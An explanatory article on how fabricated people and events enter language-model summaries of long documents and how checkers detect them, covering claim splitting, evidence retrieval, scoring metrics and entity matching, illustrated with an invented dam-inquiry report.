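# Detecting fabricated entities and events in summaries of long documents

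## What an invented person or event is, and why a long source hides it

Automatic summarisation uses a computer to turn a long text into a short one. Large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, do this fluently, and people now rely on them for documents they have no time to read, such as court files, interview transcripts, inquiry reports and whole books. Some of these summaries contain a person who does not appear in the document or an event that never happens in it, and someone who has read only the summary cannot tell.

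Researchers call such errors "hallucinations", but that word also covers wrong figures, scrambled chronology and false causes, so checking requires narrower terms. The *source* is the document that the model summarised. A *fabrication* is a person, place or event in the summary that has no basis in the source. A *distortion* is a misreport of something in the source, such as a real act credited to the wrong person. A summary is *faithful* where the source supports it.

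Newer models have not removed the problem. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) recruited readers to score summaries by human writers and five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, without telling them who or what wrote each one. On a five-point scale, the human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher than every model's on informativeness and faithfulness, but GPT-5.4 and Claude scored higher than the humans on coherence. Readers therefore cannot rely on clumsy prose to identify a bad summary.

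### The dam report, a made-up example

In this invented example, a public inquiry has published a 300-page report on the failure of a dam. The report is about 200,000 tokens long. Tokens are the units in which language models read text, and each is roughly three quarters of an English word. According to the report, chief engineer Ruth Adeyemi warned of the danger in writing on 3 March, and Mayor Daniel Price ordered the evacuation at 04:10 on 9 March. A language model then summarizes the report in four statements. A *statement* is one checkable assertion, which many papers call an atomic claim.

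| Statement in the summary | What the report contains | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| S1: Adeyemi warned in writing on 3 March | The same | Faithful |
| S2: Inspector Clara Moss closed the road | No such person | Fabricated person |
| S3: Adeyemi and Price met on 8 March and agreed to delay the evacuation | Both people, but no such meeting | Fabricated event |
| S4: Adeyemi ordered the evacuation | Price's order on 9 March | Distortion |

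S3 is by far the most damaging of the four because it accuses two identifiable people of a decision that could have led to deaths. Nothing in its wording distinguishes it from S1.

### What the source supports and what is true

Faithfulness depends only on the source, whereas a statement is *factual* if it is true of the world. A statement can be faithful without being factual, or factual without being faithful. If an inspector called Clara Moss really did close the road that night and the inquiry overlooked her, S2 would be factual but unfaithful. If the inquiry had misdated Adeyemi's letter, S1 would be faithful but false.

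Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) drew this distinction in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, using one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC news articles. Each article had five summaries, four written by systems and one taken from the journalist's own opening sentence. Three annotators marked the words in every summary that the article did not support, and classified them as *intrinsic* hallucinations, which misuse material from the article, or *extrinsic* ones, which add material that the article lacks. For example, one article concerned Zac Goldsmith's selection as a candidate for mayor of London. A system that called his rival Sadiq Khan a former mayor made an intrinsic error, and a system that wrote "Nigel Goldsmith" made an extrinsic one, because that first name was not in the article.

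In 73 to 79 per cent of the systems' summaries, all three annotators marked at least one of the same words as hallucinated. Extrinsic additions were far more common than intrinsic errors. When annotators checked the additions using Wikipedia and Google, they found that more than nine in ten were false. These rates are dated, because the systems are long obsolete and the journalists' own sentences contained unsupported material in 77 per cent of cases, since reporters add background when they introduce a story. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) still uses the terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic", but it defines the intrinsic kind more narrowly, as output that contradicts the source.

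S3 doesn't fit neatly into either version. It looks intrinsic because Adeyemi, Price and the evacuation all come from the report. But the meeting itself is an addition, and the report may not contradict it anywhere. *LongNovel* (2026), a test set of summaries of novels, deals with this by using two categories for events. "Event hallucination" covers an event that contradicts the source, for example through a changed outcome. "Event fabrication" covers actions that the source does not support, such as the meeting in S3.

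For a checker, contradicted and unsupported statements differ mainly in how much work they take. The checker can settle S4 by finding one passage, Price's order at 04:10. To establish that the meeting in S3 is not in the report, the checker has to rule out every page where it might appear, under any wording, unless the report happens to contradict S3 by placing Price in another city on 8 March. The work grows with the length of the source, and so does the temptation to stop early. Even people who knew the text had this difficulty. In *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) asked readers of 26 recent novels to judge 3,158 statements from summaries of them and to quote evidence. For 107 of the statements, the readers could find nothing to quote on either side.

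Researchers do not all agree that an unsupported addition is a fault. Maynez and colleagues considered such additions acceptable if they were true and improved the summary. Liu and colleagues object to tests that check a summary only against its source, because these penalise the context that human writers tend to add on purpose as well as the things that models tend to add by accident. In their experiments, human summaries scored below the model average only on a set of science articles, where writers were invited to explain technical terms, and the scores recovered once the test allowed outside knowledge.

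That is a fair point about science journalism, but it applies much less to the dam report. A reader of the summary wants to know what the inquiry found, and no encyclopaedia could confirm a meeting between Adeyemi and Price. It seems better to require the source to support every statement, and to let a person approve harmless additions, such as an explanation of what a spillway is.

### An invented name and an invented event

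Clara Moss is comparatively easy to catch. Her name is an *entity*, meaning a named person, organisation, place, date or quantity, and a search of the report for "Moss" finds nothing. Public cases of this sort are found in much the same way. In June 2026 Techdirt published a list of five experts whom a news site had quoted as staff of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. None of the five exists, and the foundation needed only its own staff list to check.

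An invented event between real people passes that test. Every name in S3 appears many times in the report, and the date probably does too. A public case from the same month shows the pattern on a larger scale. The consulting firm KPMG withdrew a report on AI agents in business after the bank UBS, Britain's National Health Service and others objected that its claims about them were untrue (Constantin, 2026, *KPMG pulled its AI report*). GPTZero, a company that detects machine-written text, attributed the errors to AI. The KPMG report had been public since October 2025 (Sherman, 2026, *Report on AI use in business rife with AI hallucinations*). It was not a summary of a single source, so the parallel is imperfect, but it did attribute invented actions to real organisations, and KPMG withdrew it only after those organisations objected.

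Novels supply closer parallels. Kim and colleagues found that events accounted for 31.5 per cent of the unfaithful statements they classified. In one example, a summary says that a dead writer's mother learns that another woman has sold the writer's manuscript, and confronts her. The book includes both women but no such confrontation, although a reader of such a plot would expect exactly that scene.

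Replacing invented names does not guarantee a faithful summary. *Improving Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization with Contrast Candidate Generation and Selection (2021)* describes a method that finds names absent from the source and replaces them with names that are present. When the source contained no correct replacement, the method sometimes inserted a wrong one, turning an addition into a misuse of the source. Applied to S2, such a swap might yield "Ruth Adeyemi closed the road". A search for names missing from the source would not catch this version, and it would be worse than the original because it attributes an unsupported act to a real participant.

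### How fabrications get into the summary of a long source

Part of the explanation is how software summarises texts that are too long for a model to read at once. *BooookScore* (2023) describes two procedures. In *hierarchical merging*, the software cuts the source into pieces and the model summarises each one. The model then merges neighbouring summaries, as many as fit at a time, until only one remains. In *incremental updating*, the model summarises the first piece and then revises that summary after reading each new piece. The dam report would make 25 pieces of 8,000 tokens, a size that some experiments use.

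Each time a long source is cut into shorter passages, context is lost. The standard example comes from Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*. In a chapter of *Pride and Prejudice*, a character asks the heroine for her hand, and the chapter as a whole makes it clear that he wants a dance. The model saw only a short passage and summarised it as a request for her hand in marriage. The summary now contained a proposal that nobody had made, and every later merge would use that summary.

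Wu and colleagues at OpenAI wanted to know how people can supervise an AI system on work too large for them to check whole, a problem known as scalable oversight. They divided the summarising of a book into smaller tasks. Human labellers wrote example summaries of short passages and compared pairs of summaries that the model had written, and the team used these examples and preferences to train a version of GPT-3. They then did the same with summaries of summaries. This let labellers supervise the summarising of an entire book without having read it, whereas each judgment on a whole book would have cost more than fifty times as much to collect. The final test used 40 popular books from 2020, each read by two labellers. They gave about 5 per cent of the best model's summaries a score of six out of seven, which some human summaries also received, but on average the model's summaries scored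 well below those written by people.

At each level, the labellers judged a summary only against the text the model had just received, which above the bottom level was itself a set of summaries. A merged summary could therefore repeat the marriage proposal and earn full marks because it matched its input. Wu and colleagues report that errors from lower levels compound as summaries are merged, and that whole-book summaries scored significantly lower than any of the separate steps.

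Merging can also create an event that no partial summary contained. Suppose that one partial summary of the dam report ends with Adeyemi pressing for a decision about the town, and the next begins with Price hesitating over the same decision. A model that has to join the two in one sentence, without the pages behind them, is only a short step from S3. Ou and Lapata (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, tried to prevent this kind of thing by handing the model sentences from the source along with the partial summaries at each merge. They checked the results by hand for one novel:

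| How the model made the summary | Correct | Contradicts the book | Not in the book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain merging | 59.1% | 27.3% | 13.6% |
| Merging, with source sentences as support | 72.7% | 18.2% | 9.1% |
| Merging source sentences only | 48.8% | 23.3% | 27.9% |
| One pass, without merging | 60.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |

The supporting sentences seem to have helped. But the summary written in one pass had a larger share of statements with no basis in the book than the plainly merged one, so merging cannot be the only cause. One novel and one fairly small model (Llama 3.1, with 70 billion parameters) are also weak evidence for ranking causes.

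Another cause is text in the file that is not part of the story. Books end with acknowledgements, author biographies and advertisements, and Kim and colleagues left this end matter in. It affected between 19 and 35 per cent of the summaries by four of their five models. Some summaries confused a character with a name in the end matter. One attributed Charlie's actions to a "Clair" who is not a character in the book. Another dwelt on themes of the digital age, although the story does not have a modern setting, apparently because the last pages listed the author's social media accounts. The fifth model, Claude 3 Opus, seemed unaffected, although for two books it declined to merge the partial summaries because they did not form a logical story. An inquiry report has a lot of end matter, including witness lists, letters of appointment and names of counsel, and a model could easily put somebody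 from an appendix into the events of the night.

Clara Moss appears nowhere in the report, so her name must have come from the model itself. Language models learn from large amounts of text which words tend to follow which. Accounts of floods very often include an official who closes a road, so a model can add a plausible one that the source never mentions. It can add correct details in the same way. In a sample of summaries of single news articles, Lyu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *NTS-CoT*, found unfaithful content in 28.6 per cent. They attribute such content to confusion or conflict between the model's internal knowledge and the text, but did not isolate this cause by experiment. Their explanation fits an older observation by Maynez and colleagues, in which one system correctly dated the London mayoral election to 2016, a year that the article never mentions.

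The partial summaries are worth keeping because the routes differ. Wu and colleagues note that a person can often use them to trace an isolated fact in the final summary back to the original text. If S3 is in none of the 25 first summaries, it arose in a merge. If it is in one of them, a checker only has to read the 8,000 tokens that summary covers instead of all 200,000.

### Who is in a position to notice

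People who know the source are best placed to spot a fabrication, but they are scarce and expensive. Kim and colleagues paid $200 per book for about eleven hours' work, even though they hired people who had already read the book for pleasure. A summary usually goes to someone who needs it because they have not read the source.

Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, describes an arrangement of this kind in Britain. Since April 2026 the interior ministry has used a language model to summarise asylum interviews for the official who decides the claim. Applicants may correct the interview record but never see the summary, so the one person who knows what was said cannot object to it. The ministry checked 203 of these summaries, and 45 failed. It has not published the form its staff used to mark them, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the 45 contained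 an invention and how many only left something out.

First-hand knowledge is also a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Kohno (2026), in *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, showed people a video of an accident between a car and a pedestrian, and later gave some an accurate AI-generated summary of it and others a misleading one. Those who read the misleading summary were significantly less likely to recall the accident correctly. The study used a short video rather than a 300-page report, but a member of the inquiry's staff who checks S3 from memory may still end up remembering a meeting on 8 March, and would do better to go back to the text.

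### Counting a checker's mistakes

Hence the interest in a *checker*, meaning any automatic method that gives a verdict on whether the source supports a statement or a whole summary. Checkers make mistakes in both directions, and the usual measures weigh these differently. Suppose that a longer summary of the dam report contains 100 statements, ten of them unfaithful, and that a checker produces these results:

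| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful statements | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Supported statements | 9 | 81 | 90 |

*Recall* is the share of real errors that the checker flags, here 6 out of 10, or 0.60. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of supported statements that it wrongly flags, here 9 out of 90, or 0.10. *Precision* is the share of flags that are right, here 6 out of 15, or 0.40. A person who follows up the flags will find nothing wrong in most cases, even though the false-alarm rate looks low, because supported statements outnumber errors nine to one.

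*F1* is twice the product of precision and recall, divided by their sum. Here it is 2 × 0.40 × 0.60 ÷ 1.00, or 0.48. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the accuracy on unfaithful items (0.60) and the accuracy on faithful ones (0.90), or 0.75. Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, would be 0.87, but it is misleading because a checker that never flagged anything would score 0.90. That checker's balanced accuracy would be 0.50, the same as guessing.

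F1 also depends on how common errors are in the test. If the same checker is given 50 unfaithful statements and 50 supported ones, and its rates don't change, it flags 30 of the unfaithful statements and 5 of the supported ones. Precision rises to 0.86 and F1 to 0.71, although the checker is no better. Balanced accuracy stays at 0.75. This matters when reading published results because many test sets contain far more errors than ordinary summaries do. In *LongNovel*, half of the 600 test summaries are unfaithful by design, and balanced accuracy is the main measure.

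Balanced accuracy has its own weakness, which is that checkers with very different error rates can get the same score. A checker with a recall of 0.95 and a false-alarm rate of 0.45 also scores 0.75. It would miss hardly any of the ten errors, but it would also flag about forty sound statements. Somebody who fears another S3 might accept that many false alarms, but somebody with only an afternoon for checking could not, so it is best to ask for both rates.

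It also matters whether a score refers to statements or to whole summaries. If a checker wrongly flags one supported statement in ten, and its mistakes are independent, the chance that it raises at least one false alarm on a summary of twenty faithful statements is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent.

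## Splitting the summary into statements and finding the passages that bear on them

The summary of the dam report was already split into four statements. Real summaries are written in paragraphs, so a person or a program first has to split them into statements and then find the source passages to compare with each one. Most checkers share these two steps. An error in either step is easy to miss because it shows up later, in the verdict on the summary.

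### Making each statement stand alone

Suppose S3 appears in the summary as "On 8 March she met the mayor, and they agreed to delay it." Nobody could check the second half on its own without knowing who "they" are and what "it" is. A *splitter*, now usually a prompted language model, has to fill in this information.

Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, describe a procedure with four steps. The splitter first decides whether a sentence contains anything checkable at all. It then rewrites the sentence so that it makes sense without its neighbours, drawing on the two sentences before it and the two after. S3 becomes "On 8 March Ruth Adeyemi met Mayor Daniel Price, and Adeyemi and Price agreed to delay the evacuation." Next the splitter notes any relation that a cut would destroy, which here is that the agreement happened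 at the meeting. Only then does it cut:

- S3a: Ruth Adeyemi and Daniel Price met on 8 March.
- S3b: At their meeting on 8 March, Ruth Adeyemi and Daniel Price agreed to delay the evacuation.

S3b repeats the date and the meeting because, without them, a page on which the two agree to postpone an evacuation drill in some earlier year might be mistaken for support.

Magomere and colleagues also require that each statement follow from the original sentence and add nothing to it, and that the statements together cover everything checkable in it. Their remaining requirement, that the statements be the size the particular checker handles best, is harder to meet because the only way to find that size is to try several and see which gives the most accurate verdicts.

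### Errors that the splitter adds

A good splitter makes few serious mistakes. For *VetScore* (2026), a method for checking long answers to veterinary questions, researchers checked 120 splits by hand and found problems in 11. Five changed the meaning slightly, three did not fully split a sentence, two contained an unresolved reference and one produced an uninformative statement. Correcting them changed the scores by an average of only 0.006 across the whole sample.

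Smaller models split text less reliably. *MedRAGChecker* (2026), which checks biomedical answers, uses a small splitter trained to imitate a larger one. Of 50 sets of statements from the small splitter, 12 contained redundant pieces, 8 left several facts joined together, and 3 contained a claim that was not in the original answer. *MedRAGChecker* describes these added claims as the most harmful of the three errors but rare, and reports that the checker later marks them as unsupported. When auditing a summary, that verdict would be correct for the statement but would wrongly count against the summary, which does not contain the claim. Storing each statement with the sentence it came from therefore helps.

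*CREDENCE* (2026) reports that splitters can also drop names, and that asking a language model to repair a badly split statement can create new compound ones. Without Price's name, S3b would be a statement about Adeyemi alone, and the checker would look for support for the wrong claim.

A splitter can also correct an error silently. Suppose a longer version of the dam summary correctly says in one paragraph that Price ordered the evacuation, but says two paragraphs later that Adeyemi did, as in S4. The splitter may remove the inconsistency by writing "Price" both times. The checker then finds the order at 04:10 and approves both statements, while the distortion stays in the summary. To prevent this, Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026), in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, tell the splitter to copy each claim exactly, even if it looks implausible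 or contradictory, and to use no outside knowledge. Pronouns still need to be replaced, so in practice a prompt has to allow that one change and forbid the others. Their program also extracts at most ten claims from a text, which is enough for the short texts they tested but would leave 15 statements unchecked in a summary with 25.

Splitting the summary too finely is probably the most dangerous mistake when checking for invented events. Someone could split S3 into "Adeyemi and Price met", "There was a meeting on 8 March" and "The evacuation was delayed". The report might well support all three, if the two met in January, the town council sat on 8 March and a blocked road held up the buses. Every piece would then pass, even though the meeting described in S3 never happened. An invented event between real people consists largely of real parts, so the statement has to keep the participants,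 the action and the time together.

### When splitting improves the verdict

Some studies have found that splitting makes checkers more accurate and others that it makes them less accurate, as *Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) noted. *MiniCheck* (2024), which introduced a small model for checking claims against documents, reports that splitting left GPT-4's results almost unchanged and had mixed effects on specialised checkers, at two to four times the cost. It advises against splitting until there is a clear benefit. In *Think Right, Not More* (2025), splitting claims about numbers into sub-questions made verdicts worse, mainly because some sub-questions led the model away from the central fact.

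Two studies from February 2026 partly explain the disagreement. Magomere and colleagues compared splitters on chatbot answers in six test settings. An older prompt called FActScore produced an average of 22.9 statements per text and a macro-F1 of 65.5 per cent (the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported items). Their own trained splitter produced 8.1 statements and scored 71.8. Another existing prompt, VeriScore, produced 8.3 statements with the same underlying model and scored 69.8 without any training, so much of the improvement may come from splitting less finely. Human raters found that FActScore's statements covered the content well but overlapped heavily, and that some were trivial, such as a statement that a date is a date.

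Cutting too little was also harmful. One method split texts into only 1.7 pieces on average. On a set of long chatbot answers, it correctly classified 94 per cent of the supported answers but only 8 per cent of the unsupported ones, for a balanced accuracy of 51 per cent. It also used a different checker, so its results may not be due to splitting alone. But the trained splitter reached only 56 per cent on the same answers, which contained about thirty statements each. Better splitting evidently does not solve the problem of judging a long text as a whole.

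The other study, by Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, concerns the evidence that goes with each piece. They started with 399 complex rumours from Twitter and split them into 1,169 parts. Annotators then read news articles, judged each part and marked the passages that settled it. A language model, Qwen3-14B, had to say whether the whole rumour was true:

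| What the model received | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| The whole rumour with all its evidence | 0.564 |
| Parts with correct verdicts, all the evidence repeated for each | 0.587 |
| Parts with correct verdicts, each with its own evidence | 0.627 |
| Parts without verdicts, each with its own evidence | 0.549 |
| Parts with the model's own verdicts, each with its own evidence | 0.596 |
| Parts with the model's own verdicts, all the evidence repeated for each | 0.434 |

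The last two rows come from a smaller test portion, so they are only roughly comparable with the others. Akhter and colleagues found no gain distinguishable from chance when all the evidence was repeated after every part, even with correct verdicts supplied. On one of two further collections, this repetition lowered the score from 0.755 to 0.688.

They conclude that splitting helps only if each part has its own evidence. Their results support a slightly weaker claim, because the 0.627 result came from giving the model the right answer for every part. Without those answers, splitting with well-matched evidence did worse than not splitting. Splitting therefore seems to need both good evidence for each part and reliable verdicts on the parts.

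Still, those experiments score a single verdict on each whole claim. Someone checking the dam summary also wants to know which sentence to strike out, and splitting helps with that even if overall accuracy stays the same. One event per statement, with its participants, time and place, seems a sensible default.

### Searching by words and by meaning

The simplest way to find evidence is keyword search, usually with BM25, which ranks passages by the words they share with the statement, giving rare words more weight and correcting for passage length. It works well for a rare name such as Moss but badly for S3, whose words occur on hundreds of pages and so do little to narrow the search. It would also miss a passage worded "the chief engineer conferred with the head of the council".

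In *RELiC*, Thai, Chang and colleagues (2022) measured how hard it is to search within a single book. They removed quotations from passages of literary criticism and tested whether search methods could find each one among all the passages of the same length in the novel it came from, 4,888 on average. BM25 ranked the right passage in its top ten only 6 to 7 per cent of the time, and in its top hundred 17 to 20 per cent of the time. Thai and colleagues point out that the candidates all belong to one story and mention the same people and places. Critics also tend to write about irony and theme in words that the novel never uses, so a plain statement of plot should be easier to trace than these figures suggest.

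*Embedding search* compares meaning instead of words. A model turns each sentence into a long list of numbers, its embedding, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. The program then ranks source sentences by how similar their embeddings are to the statement's, usually using cosine similarity. This can connect "conferred" with "met". In *RELiC*, though, general-purpose embedding models did only slightly better than BM25, and even a model trained for the task missed the right passage in its top hundred results in 39 per cent of cases.

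The gap between keyword and embedding search is larger on plainer claims. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) checked claims from two standard test sets against about twenty million Wikipedia passages. Keyword search found a complete set of the evidence that annotators had marked for 43 of 66 claims in one test set and 43 of 62 in the other. A hybrid of keyword and embedding search did so for 54 and 55, and embedding search alone did about as well as the hybrid.

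### The LongDocFACTScore procedure

Bishop, Xie and Ananiadou (2023), in *LongDocFACTScore*, built embedding search into a complete scoring method, which later work on long summaries has reused. It treats each sentence of the summary as a statement, without rewriting or splitting it, and takes four steps:

1. Compare the summary sentence with every sentence of the source and keep the K most similar ones, with K normally set to 3.
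2. Widen each of these by adding the sentence before it and the sentence after it.
3. Score the summary sentence against each widened passage, using any existing checker, and keep the highest score.
4. Average these highest scores over the whole summary.

If the summary has J sentences s₁ to s_J, and p₁(j) to p_K(j) are the widened passages for sentence s_j, the result is:

score = (1/J) × Σⱼ maxₖ m(sⱼ, pₖ(j))

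Here m is the checker, for which Bishop and colleagues used BARTScore. It uses a language model to estimate the probability of the summary sentence given the passage. BARTScore alone has to cut off a long source at its input limit, while the new procedure can use passages from any page.

The test covered 15 biomedical papers and 15 from other sciences, each with three machine-written summaries. Experts marked sampled sentences as supported or not. Kendall's tau measured how closely the method's ranking of the summaries matched the experts' ranking. It is 1 if the two rankings put every pair of summaries in the same order and 0 if they agree as often as they disagree. BARTScore alone scored 0.39 on the biomedical papers and 0.49 on the others, and with the new procedure it scored 0.61 on both. Leaving ties aside, a tau of 0.61 means agreement on about four pairs in five.

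One weakness of this test is that the experts did not read the papers. For each sentence they saw two short extracts, which the researchers had chosen by embedding similarity, the same kind of search the method uses. If the search missed the right passage, the experts would usually have missed it too. Bishop and colleagues also used an older collection of 40 summaries whose annotators had considered the whole article. The tau there was only 0.29, against 0.22 for BARTScore alone. This result seems the better guide to performance on a long source. Even the papers in the main test were short compared with the dam report, with averages of about 3,200 and 6,500 tokens.

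Because the formula averages the sentence scores, it can hide a single fabrication. A summary with 24 perfect sentences and one that invents a meeting would score 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1. Anyone using the procedure to look for fabrications should keep the individual sentence scores and ignore the total.

Because step 3 takes the maximum, a single passage has to support the whole statement. A statement such as "Adeyemi lost the council's confidence over the winter" may rest on six scattered pages, none of which is sufficient alone. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein, 2025) tested six checkers within this procedure and found that, on stories and court judgments, scores fell as a summary sentence resembled more of the source. The opposite happened with sets of computer science papers, perhaps because several papers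 repeated the same finding. The study had no human verdicts on these sentences, so it shows only that broad statements get lower scores, not that those scores are wrong.

### Scanning every passage or reading everything

A program can avoid the risk of a bad search by cutting the source into chunks and checking the statement against every chunk. Oukelmoun and colleagues do this at five sizes, dividing the source into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 parts, so that a statement can match either a single sentence or a longer stretch. They then look separately for the chunk that best supports the statement and the chunk that most strongly contradicts it. The method needs at most 31 checks per statement, whatever the length of the source.

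That limit suits the news articles of 700 to 800 words in their main test. But a sixteenth of the dam report is 12,500 tokens, and the small model that does their checking normally reads about 500 at a time and cuts off the rest. The report therefore has to be split into 400 chunks of 500 tokens.

Scanning also gives a checker more chances to accept an invented statement. If the checker wrongly sees support for the statement in one chunk in a thousand, and its mistakes are independent, the chance that it sees support in at least one of 400 chunks is 1 − 0.999⁴⁰⁰, or about 33 per cent. This is only a rough guide, because real mistakes cluster in chunks that mention the right people. The extra chances for error might explain why, in experiments by Bishop and colleagues, scoring every source sentence gave a slightly lower tau than scoring the best three (0.575 against 0.610).

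The remaining option is to give a language model the entire source and ask it to find the evidence. Thai and Iyyer (2025) tested this in *Literary Evidence Retrieval via Long-Context Language Models* with 292 of the missing quotations from *RELiC*, drawn from seven books averaging about 85,500 tokens. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced the right quotation about 64 per cent of the time, whereas a strong embedding search ranked it first 4.5 per cent of the time. On a subset of 40, the model got 62.5 per cent right and a human expert who had read the books got 55 per cent. The expert took about twelve minutes for each quotation and the model took 45 seconds. Some answers marked wrong were defensible, since more than one passage can support a critic's point.

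Asking the model for a verbatim quotation also lets a program quickly check that the quoted words appear in the source, although someone still has to judge whether they support the statement. If the model answers that the source contains no relevant passage, there is no quotation to check.

### Why missing evidence resembles an invention

The search for S1 can stop at Adeyemi's letter, but the search for S3 has to cover the whole report. Oukelmoun and colleagues illustrate the difference with a made-up news item of eight sentences. Its summary claims that the mayor opposed a new rail line and that the line's stations will have underground car parks. A reviewer can read the sentence that contradicts the first claim. For the second, the program can only report that no chunk gave any real support. That result is convincing for eight sentences, but for 300 pages it depends entirely on how thoroughly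 the program searched.

If the search misses the evidence for a supported statement, that statement looks invented. Because inventions are rare, even a fairly good search produces mostly false alarms. Suppose 1,000 statements from summaries of long reports include 980 that are supported and 20 that are invented, and the search misses the evidence for 10 per cent of the supported ones. Even if whoever reads the retrieved passages never makes a mistake, 98 supported statements will be flagged along with the 20 invented ones, so only 17 per cent of the 118 flags will be right.

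If f is the share of invented statements and m the share of supported statements whose evidence the search misses, the precision of the flags is f ÷ (f + m(1 − f)). With f at 2 per cent, m has to fall to about 2 per cent before even half the flags are right. The searches described above missed evidence far more often. In the experiment by Pavlíček and colleagues, the hybrid search failed to find complete evidence for 12 of 66 claims (18 per cent) and 7 of 62 (11 per cent). A single report contains much less text to search than Wikipedia, but its pages are also much more alike.

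A system can also return a verdict of "no evidence" after a successful search. Pavlíček and colleagues repeated their experiment with small collections that contained little besides the marked evidence, so the search almost always succeeded. Their system still answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that the evidence settled, and in 33 of these cases the model had been given the complete evidence. In 15 of the 33, the answer came from the model itself. In the other 18, an automatic rule overrode the model's verdict. For example, one claim denied that Labor Day could honour workers' contributions. The model's written reasoning correctly rejected the claim, but its verdict was "supported", and a rule that detects such mismatches changed this to "not enough information".

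The system had the opposite fault when it used the full Wikipedia collection. Annotators had labelled 65 of the claims as lacking evidence. The system gave the same label to 49 of them with the small collections but to only 14 with the full one, and it labelled nearly all the rest supported or refuted. Some of those verdicts may be right, since the annotators could not have read all of Wikipedia. But the small collections contained nothing on the subject of most of these claims, while the full one had whole pages about it. S3 is like the second case because the report contains a great deal about Adeyemi, Price and the evacuation, and a model may treat something close to the alleged meeting as proof of it.

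Letting the model search again does not seem to be a reliable fix. Pavlíček and colleagues tried several systems that asked follow-up questions or chose their own searches. With the small collections, these systems used two to nine times as many model calls as a single search, without a consistent gain in accuracy. With the full collection, the system with the most freedom ended up with complete evidence for fewer claims than the single search (43 and 42, against 54 and 55). These tests all used one fairly small model, with nine billion parameters, and a stronger one might search better. However, repeated searching cannot show that the unsearched pages contain no relevant evidence.

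### What a thorough search costs

For a summary with 25 statements and a source of 200,000 tokens, the options compare as follows, assuming that a retrieved passage of three sentences has about 100 tokens:

| Method | Checks or readings | Source tokens read |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding search, three passages per statement | 75 short checks | 7,500 |
| Scanning 400 chunks of 500 tokens | 10,000 short checks | 5 million |
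| Whole source, one statement at a time | 25 long readings | 5 million |
| Whole source, all statements together | 1 long reading | 200,000 |

Embedding search also has to process the whole source once to build its index, but this takes little computation. The two thorough methods in the middle read the same number of tokens, but the computation they need can differ greatly. A small checker, such as the 435-million-parameter one that Oukelmoun and colleagues use, can do the scanning on an ordinary graphics card, whereas reading 200,000 tokens at once takes a large language model. Checking all 25 statements in a single reading saves computation, but the model then has to search for 25 things at the same time and may give each of them less attention.

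Using fewer sentences also saves time. On a batch of 15 biomedical samples, Bishop and colleagues needed 8 seconds with the three most similar sentences and 134 seconds with all the sentences. Those papers were about a sixtieth as long as the dam report.

It makes sense to run the quick search first and reserve the thorough one for statements left without support. If the first search settles 20 of the 25, scanning for the other five takes 2,000 short checks instead of 10,000. A model that reads the whole source once for each of the five processes one million tokens instead of five million. The checker should also record how much of the source it searched. "No support in any of 400 chunks" helps a reviewer decide about S3, but "unsupported" may mean only that the program checked three passages.

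## Matching names, places and relations against the source

Names are the easiest part of a summary to check thoroughly, because a computer can search all 300 pages of the dam report for a name in well under a second. The simplest checkers do this for every name in the summary.

### Looking up each name

Nan, Nallapati and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-level Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, turned this search into a score. Their program runs a named-entity recogniser, a tool that marks the names in a text and labels each by type. It then looks for each name in the source and reports the share it finds:

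entity precision = names in the summary that the source contains ÷ all names in the summary

The dam summary names Adeyemi, Price and Clara Moss. Only the first two appear in the report, so the summary scores 2/3, or 0.67. If the program counts mentions instead of people, the score is 4/5, because Adeyemi's name occurs in three statements. The list of missing names is more useful than either score because it identifies S2, though S3 and S4 still pass.

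Human-written summaries can also score low. Nan and colleagues measured them in three news collections and found entity precision of about 97 per cent for CNN/Daily Mail and 91 per cent for Newsroom, but only 79 per cent for XSum, the BBC collection that Maynez and colleagues also used, where the summary is often the article's own opening sentence. Nan and colleagues suspected that models learn to invent names from examples with unmatched names. When they removed those examples and retrained the summariser BART, its entity precision on XSum rose from 93.6 to 98.2 per cent.

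### Deciding what counts as a match

Reports rarely repeat a full name, so the program has to accept shorter forms. Nan and colleagues accept any part of a name, capitalized or not, unless it is a common word such as "the", so "Obama" matches "Barack Obama". But Clara Moss would also have passed if the report had mentioned another Clara, or moss on the spillway. Nan and colleagues checked ten XSum summaries by hand and found every match correct. Ten summaries are too few to show how often such coincidences happen.

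*Entity-based SpanCopy for Abstractive Summarization to Improve the Factual Consistency* (Xiao and Carenini, 2022) uses a similar measure but compares the set of names in the summary with the set in the source. On XSum, the human-written summaries scored 40 per cent, lower than on Nan and colleagues' measure. Part of the drop may come from dates and numbers, which Nan and colleagues leave out because they take so many forms. Xiao and Carenini seem to have counted them, since they found more entities per summary. Entity precision figures from different studies are therefore hard to compare.

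For people, it is safer to start from a list of full names and link every short form to one of them. The tool in *Protagonists' Tagger in Literary Domain* (2021) does this for novels, using a list of characters that the user supplies. It recognised more than 95 per cent of the personal names in the text. Someone checking the dam report could build the list from its witness lists and add titles such as "the chief engineer". Transcripts often spell the same name in several ways, so the program might also accept names that differ by a letter or two, but show those matches to a person.

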